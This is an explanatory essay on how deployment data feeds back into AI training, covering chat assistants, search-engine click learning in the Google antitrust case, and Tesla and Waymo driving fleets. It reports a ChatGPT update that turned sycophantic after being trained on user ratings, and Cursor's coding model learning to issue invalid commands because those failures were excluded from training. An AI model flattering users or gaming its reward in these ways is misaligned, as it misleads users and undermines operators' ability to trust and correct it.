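# Deployment Data and Control over AI Behaviour

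## What deployment data is and how it returns to training

Deployment data is the data people produce by using an AI system after its release. Search engine users produce queries and clicks. Drivers using driving assistance produce camera footage and a record of each time they took over from the system, and chat assistant users produce conversations, sometimes with ratings. The company that runs the system, its operator, can train the next version on this data, so how people use one version can affect how the next one behaves.

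People in the industry call the process a data flywheel when use yields data, the data improves the system, and the better system attracts more use. People who use the term tend to make two claims. The first is that deployment data is decisive, meaning roughly that an operator with a lot of it will end up with a system that others cannot match. The second is that whoever controls the data controls how the system behaves. Checking either claim requires knowing what happens to the data between a user's click and the next release.

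### The loop, step by step

The loop starts with ordinary use, which the operator records. Some of the record is explicit feedback, a judgment that the user gives on purpose, such as four stars for a film. Much more of it is implicit feedback, behaviour that the operator reads as a judgment, such as switching the film off after ten minutes. Explicit feedback is easier to interpret but scarce. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. Implicit feedback is ambiguous, because the viewer who switched off may have hated the film or may have had to leave.

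The operator then selects and labels the data. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta trained the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Daily traffic was too large to use in full. Meta filtered it for privacy and safety, pruned very similar prompts, and then set quotas. At least 10% of the sample had to be openings of conversations, and no character could supply more than 3% of it. Paid annotators then compared alternative responses to the same conversation, flagged needless refusals and rewrote poor answers.

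Training on the result takes two main forms. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, as when a company trains a general speech recogniser further on doctors' dictation. For a chat model, the examples are mostly conversations with a good answer to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the system produces its own outputs, each output is given a number called a reward, and training makes outputs like the highly rewarded ones more likely, so no example answer is needed.

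*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simplified version of the reward used to train autocomplete in Cursor, a code editor. The reward is 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* − 0.25. Training therefore pushes the model to make a suggestion only when *p* exceeds 25%. With rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, the threshold would be 50%, and the same programmers with the same preferences would have trained a model that makes fewer suggestions.

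Most people who chat with an assistant don't rate its answers. Operators therefore use a second model, called a reward model, to predict which responses people would prefer, much as a streaming service predicts how many stars a viewer would give a film they haven't seen. Meta's reward model assigns each response a score *r*. Training adjusts the scores so that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)). If the scores are equal, that probability is 50%, and if A's score is two points higher, it is about 88%. The reward model can then score any number of responses that no person has read, and reinforcement learning uses those scores as rewards.

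Finally, the operator runs an A/B test, giving the new version to randomly chosen users and comparing them with users of the old one. Meta typically gave 10% of traffic to each group and compared them over a week. If the operator likes the result, it releases the new version, and people's conversations with that version provide data for the next round of training.

Rounds vary in length. Meta went through 15 versions in about 15 months, while *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours for Composer, Cursor's coding model. Even at that speed, a user's reaction changes a later version, not the one they are using.

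### Other sources of training data

Operators can train models on four alternatives to deployment data. Web text, which people wrote for their own purposes, gives a language model most of its general knowledge. Paid annotation consists of questions and answers that workers write from scratch, following an operator's instructions. Synthetic data comes from models. Automatically checkable tasks come with a way to test success, such as the tests a program must pass or the one right answer to a sum.

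Tasks that can be checked automatically matter here because training on them needs no user. Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues identify the simulated user as the weak point of this method, because a programmer who directs the work is much harder to simulate than a computer that runs commands. Social chat is the opposite case, since, as Nie and colleagues point out, no automatic check can establish that a conversation was engaging.

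In practice, a single training example often mixes these kinds. In Meta's process, the prompt could come from a real user, the answer from one of several models (including larger ones that Meta never deployed in the product), and the score from a reward model that relied mainly on paid annotators' comparisons. Training on such an example is training on deployment data, even though the user contributed only the prompt.

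### From search clicks to BlenderBot 3

The practice is older than chatbots. Joachims's *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002) proposed training search rankings on the links people clicked, when the usual training material was experts' judgments of relevance. His main insight was that clicks are evidence of relative relevance. If a user clicks the first, third and seventh results, this suggests that the third looked better than the second, which the user presumably read and passed over. It does not establish that the clicked pages are good, because the user may never have seen a better one at rank 50. From a couple of hundred training examples of this kind, his method learned to serve one group of users better than Google did.

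Dialogue researchers later took up the idea. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) observed that most of a chatbot's conversations take place after its training ends. They built a chatbot that imitated users' replies when a conversation seemed to go well and asked for feedback when it did not. In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) put a model into a free fantasy role-playing game with more than 13,000 players, trained it on what the players wrote, and redeployed it.

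In August 2022 Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on a public website. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued in *BlenderBot 3* that paid workers cost too much to recruit at scale and may not share the interests of real users. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) reported in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* that about 30% of participants held adversarial conversations or sent toxic messages. The team nevertheless used the data to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x, and evaluators rated 94.4% of its responses as good, compared with 85.3% for the original.

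### Three claims inside "decisive"

The word "decisive" implies that more deployment data improves the system substantially, that nothing else substitutes for it, and that rivals cannot obtain it. If an operator's data met only the first condition, it would be useful but would give the operator no lasting advantage.

Testing the first claim requires varying the amount of data while keeping the model and training method fixed, which produces a learning curve. Comparing successive product versions gives weaker evidence. Seven of the eight versions Meta released after its characters' public launch raised engagement (how often and how long people use a product) in A/B tests, but Meta was also changing things other than the data. Adding image generation on request, by itself, raised one engagement measure by 1.7%. These tests also measured engagement, and testing for gains in accuracy would require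 a separate learning curve.

The second claim requires a comparison with the best alternative, and the evidence from the BlenderBot experiments is mixed. Xu and colleagues trained one reward model on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users and another on 22,928 ratings from paid crowdworkers. The model trained on user ratings had an accuracy of 80.7%, while the one trained on crowdworker ratings reached 88.8% with about a quarter as much data. Adding cleaned user ratings to the crowdworker data raised accuracy only to 89.2%. The test somewhat favours the crowdworker ratings, because it counted an answer as correct when it matched the unanimous verdict of three annotators.

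The results for safety were different. The filter that Meta had trained on four existing datasets scored 51 out of 100 at detecting unsafe messages in BlenderBot's real conversations, and 98 after training on annotated examples from those conversations. Part of that gap arose because the old filter had been running on the site, so the unsafe messages left in the data were ones it had missed. Even so, the four datasets were clearly inadequate training for what users would type.

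Fresh data may be hard to replace, even with an operator's own older data. Meta compared training the same model on prompts from traffic to its latest version with training it on prompts from earlier versions, and the fresh prompts produced 10.6% more engagement among active users.

The third claim, that rivals cannot get deployment data, is false in its absolute form, because they can get some. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) trained four open models from other developers on 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with OpenAI's models, using people's follow-up messages as implicit feedback. All four improved on AlpacaEval, a test of answer quality, by between 0.9 and 8.2 percentage points, although one got worse at hard mathematics and coding prompts. Because the study used only 14,000 conversations,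 with models as old as GPT-3.5, it does not settle whether a rival can get enough deployment data, or data that is recent enough.

### Five decisions and one thumbs-down

Control over behaviour also consists of separate decisions. Through its data policy and release process, an operator decides five things: what to record, what to keep, how to label it, how much weight or reward to give it, and which version to ship. Suppose a user asks a chat assistant for a three-sentence summary, receives a full page, and presses thumbs-down.

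Operators can collect a user's rating only if they build a way to give one, such as a feedback button. *Flywheel design space*, a guide to building such loops for public AI, contrasts products that rely on ratings with products that have no feedback buttons and instead measure conversation length and time spent. The operator also decides whether to collect other messages along with the rated response. When a user rates a response, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has otherwise opted out of training, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years, detached from the user's ID, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*.

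The operator may then discard the rating. For BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues trained a model on users' ratings, compared each person's ratings with its predictions, and dropped people who disagreed with it too often, assuming they were careless or hostile. This method can't distinguish such people from users with unusual but sincere tastes. Discarding data can also distort training. Cursor at first left out examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model was never penalised for these commands and learned to issue them on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples and counting them as failures.

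If the rating is kept, someone has to interpret it. The user disliked the length, but a thumbs-down alone could equally mean the answer had a factual error. BlenderBot 3 asked users for a reason, and Meta then had crowdworkers judge some of the same messages. The crowdworkers rated 53% of the messages that users had marked nonsensical as good, along with 38% of those marked off topic. When the two groups disagree, the operator has to choose whose judgment goes into the training set.

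That choice moved results a great deal. In tests on a small version of BlenderBot, Xu and colleagues put the same deployment records to work in several ways and measured the share of responses that their reward model approved:

| Use of the deployment data | Approved responses |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 83.3% |
| Imitate everything users wrote | 79.0% |
| Imitate everything the bot wrote | 84.2% |
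| Learn directly from users' thumbs | 85.1% |
| Learn from labels supplied by the reward model | 90.4% |
| The same, with a second round | 94.5% |

The last two figures make the method look better than it is, because the reward model that supplied the labels also graded the results. On a separate measure, overlap with replies written by experts, the best version raised the score only from 16.5 to 17.8. On both measures, though, the most naive use of the data made the system perform worse than not using the data at all.

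Developers next choose how much weight to give each signal, and thumbs-down data can be dropped again at this stage. Meta trained predictors of several user reactions for its characters, including thumbs-down, but in the end used only the predictors for thumbs-up and for whether the user continued the conversation. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Meta model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights on helpfulness and safety were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. In an A/B test, the version with a weight of 0.1 drew 9.7% more hearts than the version with a weight of 0, and the version with a weight of 0.3 drew 28% more. Helpfulness scores fell further as the weight on hearts increased.

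The fifth decision is whether to release the trained model. User ratings also inform this decision, since OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down among their measures. In April 2025 the company had a candidate update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, whose training had used those ratings as an additional reward signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update. The model turned out to be markedly sycophantic (prone to please people at the expense of accuracy or their own interests), and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout.

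## Search engines: how much more user data improves results

A lawsuit has made public much of how a search engine learns from its users. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled in *United States v. Google* that Google had broken antitrust law to protect its monopoly in general search. Part of the case depended on how much user data improves a search engine, if at all, so engineers and executives testified about a ranking system that Google normally keeps secret. Economists have studied the same question with data from Yahoo, Bing and Cliqz, a small German search engine that has since closed. Nearly everyone involved accepts that more data helps, with diminishing returns beyond some point, but they disagree about how much a rival still gains once it has a fair amount.

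### How clicks train a ranking

Google's click data includes which results a user chooses, whether and how quickly the user returns to the results page, how long the pointer hovers over a result, and how the user scrolls. The time a user spends on a page before returning is called dwell time. If someone searching for "jaguar top speed" returns from the first result after four seconds and then spends three minutes on the third, those times suggest that the third page answered the question and the first did not.

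One visit is weak evidence, so the engine pools the visits of everyone who typed the same query and works out, for each page, figures such as the share of searchers who clicked it. Musgrave, Han and Gupta, in *Measuring Service-Level Learning Effects in Search Via Query-Randomized Experiments*, note that most modern ranking systems use totals of this kind. The ranking system combines them with evidence that needs no users, such as the words on the page. If the third page keeps winning long visits it moves up, later searchers find it sooner, and their clicks enter the totals in turn. (Engineers also have to allow for people's habit of clicking whatever is at the top.)

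Ranking pages by their clicks works well for common queries and badly for rare ones. Suppose 30% of searchers would click page A and 20% would click page B. After the engine has shown each page 1,000 times, chance typically shifts the measured gap by about 2 percentage points, so A's lead is clear. After it has shown each page ten times, the typical shift is about 19 points, and B will look better roughly one time in five. A popular query may reach 1,000 showings within an hour, while an unusual one may not reach that many in years.

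### What the court found inside Google

Judge Mehta found that user data improves Google's results at every stage. Google uses data on which sites people visit to choose which pages to collect from the web and how often to return to them. It uses past queries to work out what its index, the stored collection of pages it searches, has to cover. People who mistype a query and then correct it supply examples for Google's spelling system.

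Google's older ranking signals rely largely on memorization. Navboost records which pages people clicked after entering a query. Google trains it on 13 months of user data, down from 18 months before 2017. Glue, which trial testimony described as a relative of Navboost, also learns from clicks. A third signal, Query-based Salient Terms, learns which words should appear on a good page for a query. For example, a page answering "1600 Pennsylvania Avenue" should mention the White House.

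Newer systems, including RankBrain, RankEmbed and RankBERT, learn patterns of language, which lets Google apply what it learns from queries with many clicks to queries with few or none. Google still trains these systems on user data, but with about a billion examples, compared with up to a trillion for the older signals. Some parts of the search engine need no user data. The Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts, draws on third-party data feeds and other sources, according to excerpts from the court's 2025 remedies opinion in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*.

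Google receives nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. Bing would need more than 17 years to collect the 13 months of data that Google uses for Navboost, so Google collects data about 16 times as fast as Bing.

The gap is widest for rare queries. Michael Whinston, an economist testifying for the government, compared 3.7 million distinct query phrases and found that 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. On mobile the figures were 98.4% and 1%, and 99.8% of Google's rare mobile queries never appeared on Bing. These figures count each phrase once, however many people typed it, so the overlap in actual searches must be much larger. They also count differently worded phrases with the same meaning as separate queries.

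Pandu Nayak, a Google search executive, testified that each additional piece of data adds less value, although the total "continues to increase a little bit". Judge Mehta accepted that returns diminish but found that nobody had established at what point they start to diminish. He also found that a search engine with little data can improve meaningfully when it gains a small amount more.

### The learning curve

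A simple formula makes the dispute easier to state. Researchers often describe learning from data with the curve

error = *a* × *N*^(−β)

where *N* is the amount of data, *a* is a constant that depends on the system, and β measures how quickly the error falls as data accumulates. If two engines share the same *a* and β, and the leader has nine times as much data, the leader's error is 9^(−β) times the rival's. With β = 0.1 that comes to about 80%, so a rival making 100 mistakes would face a leader making 80. With β = 0.5 it comes to 33%.

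The value of β therefore matters more than the exact size of the gap. If β stays at 0.1, raising the leader's advantage from nine times to 19 times lowers its relative error only from 80% to about 74%.

*Scale Effects in Web Search*, by He, Kannan and colleagues, states that the error of an efficiently designed search engine falls with the square root of the data (β = 0.5). The paper presents this as a well-known statistical property and does not estimate it. Chance shifts shrink at the same rate in the example of pages A and B, where a hundred times as many showings cut the typical shift from 19 points to 2.

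A search engine as a whole can easily improve more slowly than that. Much of the new data comes from queries the engine already handles well, and harder queries keep arriving. Some error is also unavoidable, because some queries are ambiguous and no page answers some questions well. When unavoidable error makes up a large share of the total, total error barely falls even if the rest falls fast.

### Measuring the gain

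Di He and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, measured the value of data by comparing queries that had many past clicks with queries that had few, using hundreds of billions of searches on two unnamed search engines. The click-through rate, the share of searches that lead to a click, was some 20 percentage points higher for the most common queries than for the rarest. Some of this gap may exist because common queries are easier, since almost any engine can return the right result for "facebook".

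They therefore followed individual queries as these became popular. They chose about 8,000 queries on one engine and 10,000 on the other that had fewer than 200 clicks in the first three months and between 1,000 and 2,000 over the year. As each query gathered its first thousand clicks, its click-through rate rose by about 2 percentage points, a tenth of the gap in the raw comparison. The rise came mostly from the engine learning to rank the right pages higher, not from new web pages, since about 98% of clicks throughout went to pages that were not new to the engine.

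An ordinary A/B test would not have isolated this effect. Musgrave and colleagues point out that operators usually let both versions use the same pool of past clicks. If the new version attracts more informative clicks, the old version uses them too, and the measured difference no longer shows how much the data helped.

Using Yahoo's search logs, *Learning from Data and Network Effects* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2020) found that results for a keyword improve as more people search for it, and improve faster when the engine has longer search histories for those people. An earlier version of the work, *The Effect of Big Data on Recommendation Quality* (Schäfer, Sapi and Lorincz, 2018), reported that personal information "massively increases the speed of learning". If this is right, an engine that keeps longer search histories can learn faster than another with the same number of users.

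Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, used Bing's internal logs to sample 43,991 queries that Bing had no record of in the previous year, and tracked each one for the next twelve months. A weakness of this method is that the people searching for a query change over time. People who search for a news event on the first day may be keener to click than people who check a date a month later. To address this, Allcott and colleagues counted only changes in clicks that followed from a change in the top result. This assumes that extra data affects clicks only through the results Bing shows and their order.

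The share of searchers who click the top result rises by a roughly constant amount each time the data doubles. Going from one search to 5,000 adds 6.1 percentage points, or about half a point per doubling. Allcott and colleagues estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. If every search without a click on the top result counted as an error, this would reduce errors by less than 2%, compared with 20% in the example with β = 0.1. But many of those searches are not errors. The user may have read the answer on the results page or preferred the second link.

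He and colleagues raise the same difficulty about their own figures. Both of their engines had click-through rates of around 70% on rare queries. They argue that if a newcomer could reach 60% with standard methods, a gain of 2 or 3 points would be 20% to 30% of the range in which engines compete. The 60% is only an illustration, but the example shows why a small change in click-through rate need not mean a small change in quality.

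### An experiment with the algorithm held fixed

Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues varied the amount of data directly in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2025), whereas the three projects above inferred its effect from the ordinary running of a search engine. In April 2020, Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and produced results for 5,000 queries at twelve levels of click data, from 0.1% to 100% of what it had. A page with ten recorded clicks for a query kept five of them at the 50% level, one at the 10% level and none at the 1% level. Research assistants and online workers then scored the top five results for 493 of the queries, without knowing which engine had produced them. They also scored results from Google and Bing.

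For popular queries, the quality of Cliqz's results stopped improving with about 20% of its data, but for rare queries it was still improving with all of it. Raters found Cliqz about as good as Google on popular queries and much worse on rare ones, where Google's quality dropped only slightly. A second measure, the overlap between Cliqz's top five results and Google's, also levelled off for popular queries and kept rising for rare ones as data increased.

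Klein and colleagues consider their estimates conservative, partly because an engine with less data would also have a less well-trained algorithm. However, they rounded reduced click counts down, so a page with a single recorded click lost it at every data level below 100%. If they had deleted half the clicks at random, about half of those single clicks would have survived. Rare queries depend on such clicks more than popular ones do, so the experiment may overstate how steeply results for rare queries decline.

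The comparison between engines doesn't isolate the effect of user data, because Google also has a larger index and different software, and either could help it with rare queries. The experiment shows that data accounts for some of the gap on rare queries, but not how much, or whether Cliqz would have caught up with Google if it had Google's data.

Klein and colleagues also describe a field experiment at a smaller Chinese search engine, which had been using the market leader's autocomplete service to generate search suggestions. When the engine removed access to that service for randomly chosen users, the click-through rate on its suggestions fell by 4.6%, even though its software, unlike Cliqz's, could adapt to the loss.

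### Where the studies disagree

The click-based studies find effects of similar size. Allcott and colleagues made the comparison themselves. When the number of searches for a query rises from 300 to 1,900, He and colleagues found a gain of about 2 points, and the Bing model implies 1.5. When it rises from one to 5,000, Schäfer and Sapi's *Complementarities in learning from data*, the published version of the Yahoo study, reports a gain of 3 to 5 points, and the Bing model implies 6.1.

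The studies diverge on how much of search is rare enough to benefit:

| Study | What counts as rare | Share of searches |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Queries that gain significantly from more data | Perhaps 15% |
| Allcott and colleagues | Fewer than 100 searches on Bing in a year | 38.7% |
| Klein and colleagues | About one search a week in Cliqz's data | 74% |

Much of this spread comes from the definitions. Cliqz had few users and the sample covered one week, so a query that looked rare there could be fairly common on Google. The 74% figure therefore applies to a very small engine, not to search engines in general.

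He and colleagues add that search engines can answer rare queries using data from related ones. The first time anyone entered "Pasadena Ethiopian Restaurant", as far as they could tell, both engines gave excellent results, because plenty of people had already searched for restaurants, for Ethiopian food and for Pasadena. They grouped queries that led people to similar pages, which reduced about 1.1 billion distinct queries to roughly 118 million underlying intentions. A thousand searches for related queries predicted a gain of about 2 points in click-through rate, with a plausible range from almost nothing to 4.5. Even after this pooling, some 10% of queries had fewer than 1,000 relevant observations. Larger engines also find more of these links between queries, so part of the benefit of scale is that they can reuse data better.

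The studies also differ in how much their engines stood to gain from more data. For most of Cliqz's traffic, more data still improved results quickly. He and colleagues judged that both of their large engines were "well into the region of diminishing returns", though still gaining. This difference largely explains why two papers reach such different views on sharing data. Klein and colleagues think a small engine needs access to the leader's data to compete, but that access alone would probably not be enough. Allcott and colleagues simulated giving Google's data to Bing, already a large engine, and found that Google's share of the US desktop market stayed at 88.9%.

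That second result depends on users as well as on data. In an experiment with 2,354 people, Allcott and colleagues reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results for some of those they had paid to try it. These users noticed and rated Bing lower, but the estimated fall in its market share, 3.4 points, was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. If people rarely switch when results get visibly worse, they are unlikely to switch because results improve by a point. Better results would still benefit the people who use them, even if market share barely changed. Allcott and colleagues call their data-sharing analysis more speculative than the rest of their paper.

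The studies also differ in how they treat personal history. The Yahoo studies found that it speeds up learning, while Klein and colleagues excluded it by using results that were the same for every user. They cite research on Google in Germany that found results often varied by region but rarely by person. Both findings can be true, since an engine might use long histories to interpret clicks and then show everyone the same improved ranking.

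Google tracks what a user does over a session and keeps user data for 18 months. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes on privacy, does neither. Its founder, Gabriel Weinberg, testified that if it receives 100 searches for cat pictures in a day, it does not know whether they came from one person or a hundred. The Yahoo evidence suggests that this policy would make DuckDuckGo learn more slowly from each search than Google does. DuckDuckGo also has fewer searches to learn from.

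### Google's reply

Google conceded in the case that user interaction data "has some utility for search quality". But it argued that the amount of data matters less than what a company does with it, and that rivals fell behind because they invested and innovated less.

Google's main evidence was an experiment by its expert witness, the computer scientist Edward Fox. He retrained several of Google's ranking signals, including Navboost and RankBrain, on about as much data as Bing was estimated to have. He then ran the retrained signals on a sample of mobile queries and had people score the results. He concluded that the difference in user data explained only 2.9% of the quality gap between Google and Bing.

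Judge Mehta gave the experiment little weight. He reasoned that if Google could do nearly as well with Bing's data, it would have little need to collect and store so much more, and that Google had not tried to repeat or use the finding outside the lawsuit. This suggests that the extra data improves results, but only indirectly, since Google also uses the data to select advertisements and might keep it for that purpose even if it did little for ranking.

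His other, more substantial objection is that Fox began with finished ranking signals, which Google's engineers had designed over many years by watching what users did. Douglas Oard, an expert for the other side, testified that measuring the full value of the data would mean replaying 20 years of search engine development. Fox's experiment measured how much data Google needs to run its existing methods, but not how much it needed to invent them. The Cliqz experiment has the same limitation, because it also held the algorithm fixed.

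Fox's result and the Cliqz result are compatible if the benefit of more user data levels off somewhere between Cliqz's scale and Bing's. Cutting Google's data to Bing's level would then barely hurt its results, while cutting the data of an engine as small as Cliqz would make its results for rare queries much worse. Judge Mehta argued that if Bing really had passed the point of diminishing returns, Microsoft had needed decades and a deal for Yahoo's data to get there, which would leave little hope for a newcomer.

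Parts of the trial record support Google's account. According to one exhibit, Bing was 25 times worse than Google on failures caused by a page missing from the index, and better indexes depend heavily on spending. Microsoft was also late to mobile search. Judge Mehta found that Bing had come close to matching Google's quality on desktop computers, despite having far less data overall. However, he credited this partly to the searches Bing receives as the default on Microsoft's Edge browser, which supports the argument that user data improves results. He added that query volume alone would not make a rival competitive, since it would still have to build a good product.

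### Do language models replace clicks?

A system that understands language should need fewer examples of what people click. Given the query "vacuum cleaner for a small apartment with pets", a language model can work out that the user wants a vacuum cleaner, not an apartment. Google's history supports this, since its newer ranking systems use about a thousandth as many training examples as its older ones. That reduction is much larger than the 16-fold gap in data between Google and Bing. Neeva, a subscription search engine started by former Google executive Sridhar Ramaswamy, built a spelling corrector with machine learning and relied less on user logs. Search engines can also produce AI-written answers at the top of a results page without user data.

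Choosing which pages to show is a different task, and the witnesses thought clicks still mattered for it. Ramaswamy testified that finding the most relevant pages for a query "still benefits enormously from query click information". Eric Lehman, a former senior Google engineer, expected the role of user data to shrink over the following five or ten years but not to disappear. MUM, a language model Google uses in ranking, reached roughly human-level performance on one of the company's internal measures, but it did not replace Navboost. Google's documents also showed that Navboost kept results fresh better than language models did. That makes sense for breaking news, because clicks can show within hours which page is useful, while a model trained last month has no data on the event.

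This testimony dates from 2023, and language models have improved greatly since. The logs in the studies of Yahoo, Bing and Cliqz end in January 2023 or earlier, so none of the studies tests a ranking built around a current model. But in September 2025 the court again treated user data as a critical input for search engines. It also ordered Google to share some of its click-and-query data with qualified competitors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*.

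Google also kept the older signals for a reason that has more to do with control than quality. Nayak testified that deep learning systems are much harder to understand, and that Google had not turned its ranking over to them. An engineer can look up which clicks lifted a page in a system like Navboost, but tracing the same decision through a language model is much harder, even for the company that trained it.

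## Driving fleets: which miles are kept, labelled and learned from

A company that trains driving software on its customers' trips has to discard most of what the cars record, usually before any person has seen it, because the cameras produce far too much video to keep. A search engine, by contrast, can keep every click, because a click takes up almost no space.

Most of the debate about what this data is worth concerns two American companies, Tesla and Waymo. Tesla sells cars with Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches the road and takes over when it makes a mistake. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. Tesla's customers have covered about fifty times as many miles with FSD on as Waymo's taxis have covered without a driver, but Waymo offers driverless rides in more cities.

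### From the road to the training set

Selection starts inside the car. Engineers write triggers, which are conditions that make the car save a short clip and upload it. Obvious triggers include the driver taking over, sudden braking, and an object that the software can't clearly classify as a plastic bag or a dog. Engineers can also send the fleet a request for footage they are short of, such as school buses with their lights flashing. The car eventually overwrites any footage it doesn't save this way.

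By a rough estimate, people can review only a small fraction of the driving. In late April 2026 Tesla's fleet was covering about 29 million miles a day with FSD on, according to Sina Auto's *Tesla FSD mileage passes 10 billion miles* (2026, in Chinese), which cites Tesla's safety page. At 30 miles an hour that is nearly a million hours a day, and each car has eight outside cameras. One Tesla annotator described reviewing five to six hours of footage a day, according to Mulach's *Tesla Autopilot developers told to ignore road signs, mind their own business*. Reuters (2026), which interviewed nine former annotators and a former engineer, puts the staff of Tesla's labelling office in Utah at about 300 in mid-2025. At five to six hours each, 300 people would review about 1,650 hours a day, or roughly one hour in every 600 that the fleet drives with FSD on. The share that gets some kind of label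 is higher, because Tesla has annotators elsewhere and software can label clips too, but automatic rules must still do nearly all of the selecting.

Annotators mark the lane lines, kerbs and signs in a clip, and note where the car drove well or badly. They report serious problems to engineers. The planner, the software that chooses the car's path, can then learn by imitating what human drivers did in the recorded situations. It can also learn through reinforcement in a simulator, with a reward for, say, making progress without hitting anything.

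Takeovers are especially useful for imitation learning because the clips contain both the system's mistake and a person's correction. Good drivers rarely drift towards a kerb, so ordinary footage contains few examples of steering back from one.

Takeovers are an incomplete measure of good driving, though, because they miss faults the driver doesn't mind. A driver who is happy to do 45 in a 35 zone won't intervene, so the speeding will produce no takeover clip. To collect those clips, engineers have to write a separate trigger for speeding, and then decide that someone should work on them.

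### Waymo's scaling study

The most detailed public evidence on how driving software improves with data comes from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models of different sizes to predict traffic. Each model received five seconds of history (the road layout, traffic lights and movements of everyone nearby) and predicted the next eleven seconds for eight road users, including the Waymo car. The model built each path from a fixed set of small movements, much as a language model builds a sentence from words.

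The training data came from 5.6 million miles, or 447,000 hours, of driving by human safety drivers. To keep quality high, the team left out every mile that software had driven, even partly. They then cut 30-second segments from nearly six million trips and filtered them for segments that were "valid, interesting and diverse". Tesla's fleet covers 5.6 million miles in under five hours. Waymo has a large store of driverless miles but used none of them for this study, though its commercial system may well learn from other data too.

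The main results are that the best model size grows as *C*^0.63 and the best number of training examples as *C*^0.44, where *C* is the total computation used for training. The margins on the exponents are 0.08 and 0.06, respectively. An operator with ten times the computation should therefore train a model about 4.3 times as large on about 2.8 times as many examples.

It is easy to read more into these numbers than they contain. They describe how to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more data, whereas the β in the learning curve for search engines describes how fast errors fall as data grows. Baniodeh and colleagues write the model's error as

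error = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *N* is the size of the model, *D* is the number of examples and *E* is error that no amount of either would remove. The two published exponents fix the ratio of β to α, at about 1.4, but neither value alone. Someone who wanted to know what ten times the miles would buy would need β itself.

The study suggests that driving needs a lot of data. For the same amount of computation, the best driving model was about a fiftieth of the size of the best language model, and was trained on more examples instead. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so the training data must include a lot of driving straight ahead for each rare event, such as a fire engine coming the wrong way. If so, choosing harder clips could partly replace collecting more miles. They cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues that found significant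 gains from raising the share of rare scenarios.

They also found that the improvement was levelling off at the largest budgets. They can't yet tell whether this is because people on the road are predictable only up to a point, because the dataset was too small, or because the description of each scene was too crude.

A model can predict traffic well and still drive badly, so the team also had the models drive a simulated car among other simulated cars that could react to it. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made significantly more or less progress than the human driver had made in the same place. Failures fell steadily as training computation rose. Model size and data grew together, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of data. It also treats the human driver as the standard, so a car that was much more cautious would fail.

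At each step in this test, the software generated 128 possible paths and picked the one closest on average to the others, with a bonus for paths that made more progress. Engineers set the size of this bonus, so they could make the same model, trained on the same miles, drive more assertively by increasing it. The team adjusted the bonus for each model so that all of them were about equally assertive, because otherwise the test would have partly compared driving styles.

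In a final experiment, the team trained models only on the road users around the Waymo car and then tested them on the car itself. Ten miles of observing other road users were as useful as two or three miles of demonstrations by a safety driver. The observations all came from Waymo's own sensors, so miles from a different kind of car might be less useful. Still, the result somewhat supports the idea that a lot of second-rate data can replace a smaller amount of good data.

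### Ten billion miles and two hundred million

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that safe unsupervised driving would require about 10 billion miles of real-world data. Tesla's safety page showed that the fleet had passed that total on 4 May 2026. Later that month, Tesla still told owners on its website that FSD needs "active driver supervision", Reuters reported.

Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, according to a notice from the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026). On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company didn't say whether this includes miles with a human supervisor. In July it had reported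 just over 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). The fleet has grown quickly since, but a good part of the 10 million miles was probably supervised.

| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Miles supervised by car owners | Over 10 billion (May 2026) | None |
| Robotaxi miles | Over 10 million, perhaps including supervised ones (December 2026) | Over 200 million, all driverless (August 2026) |
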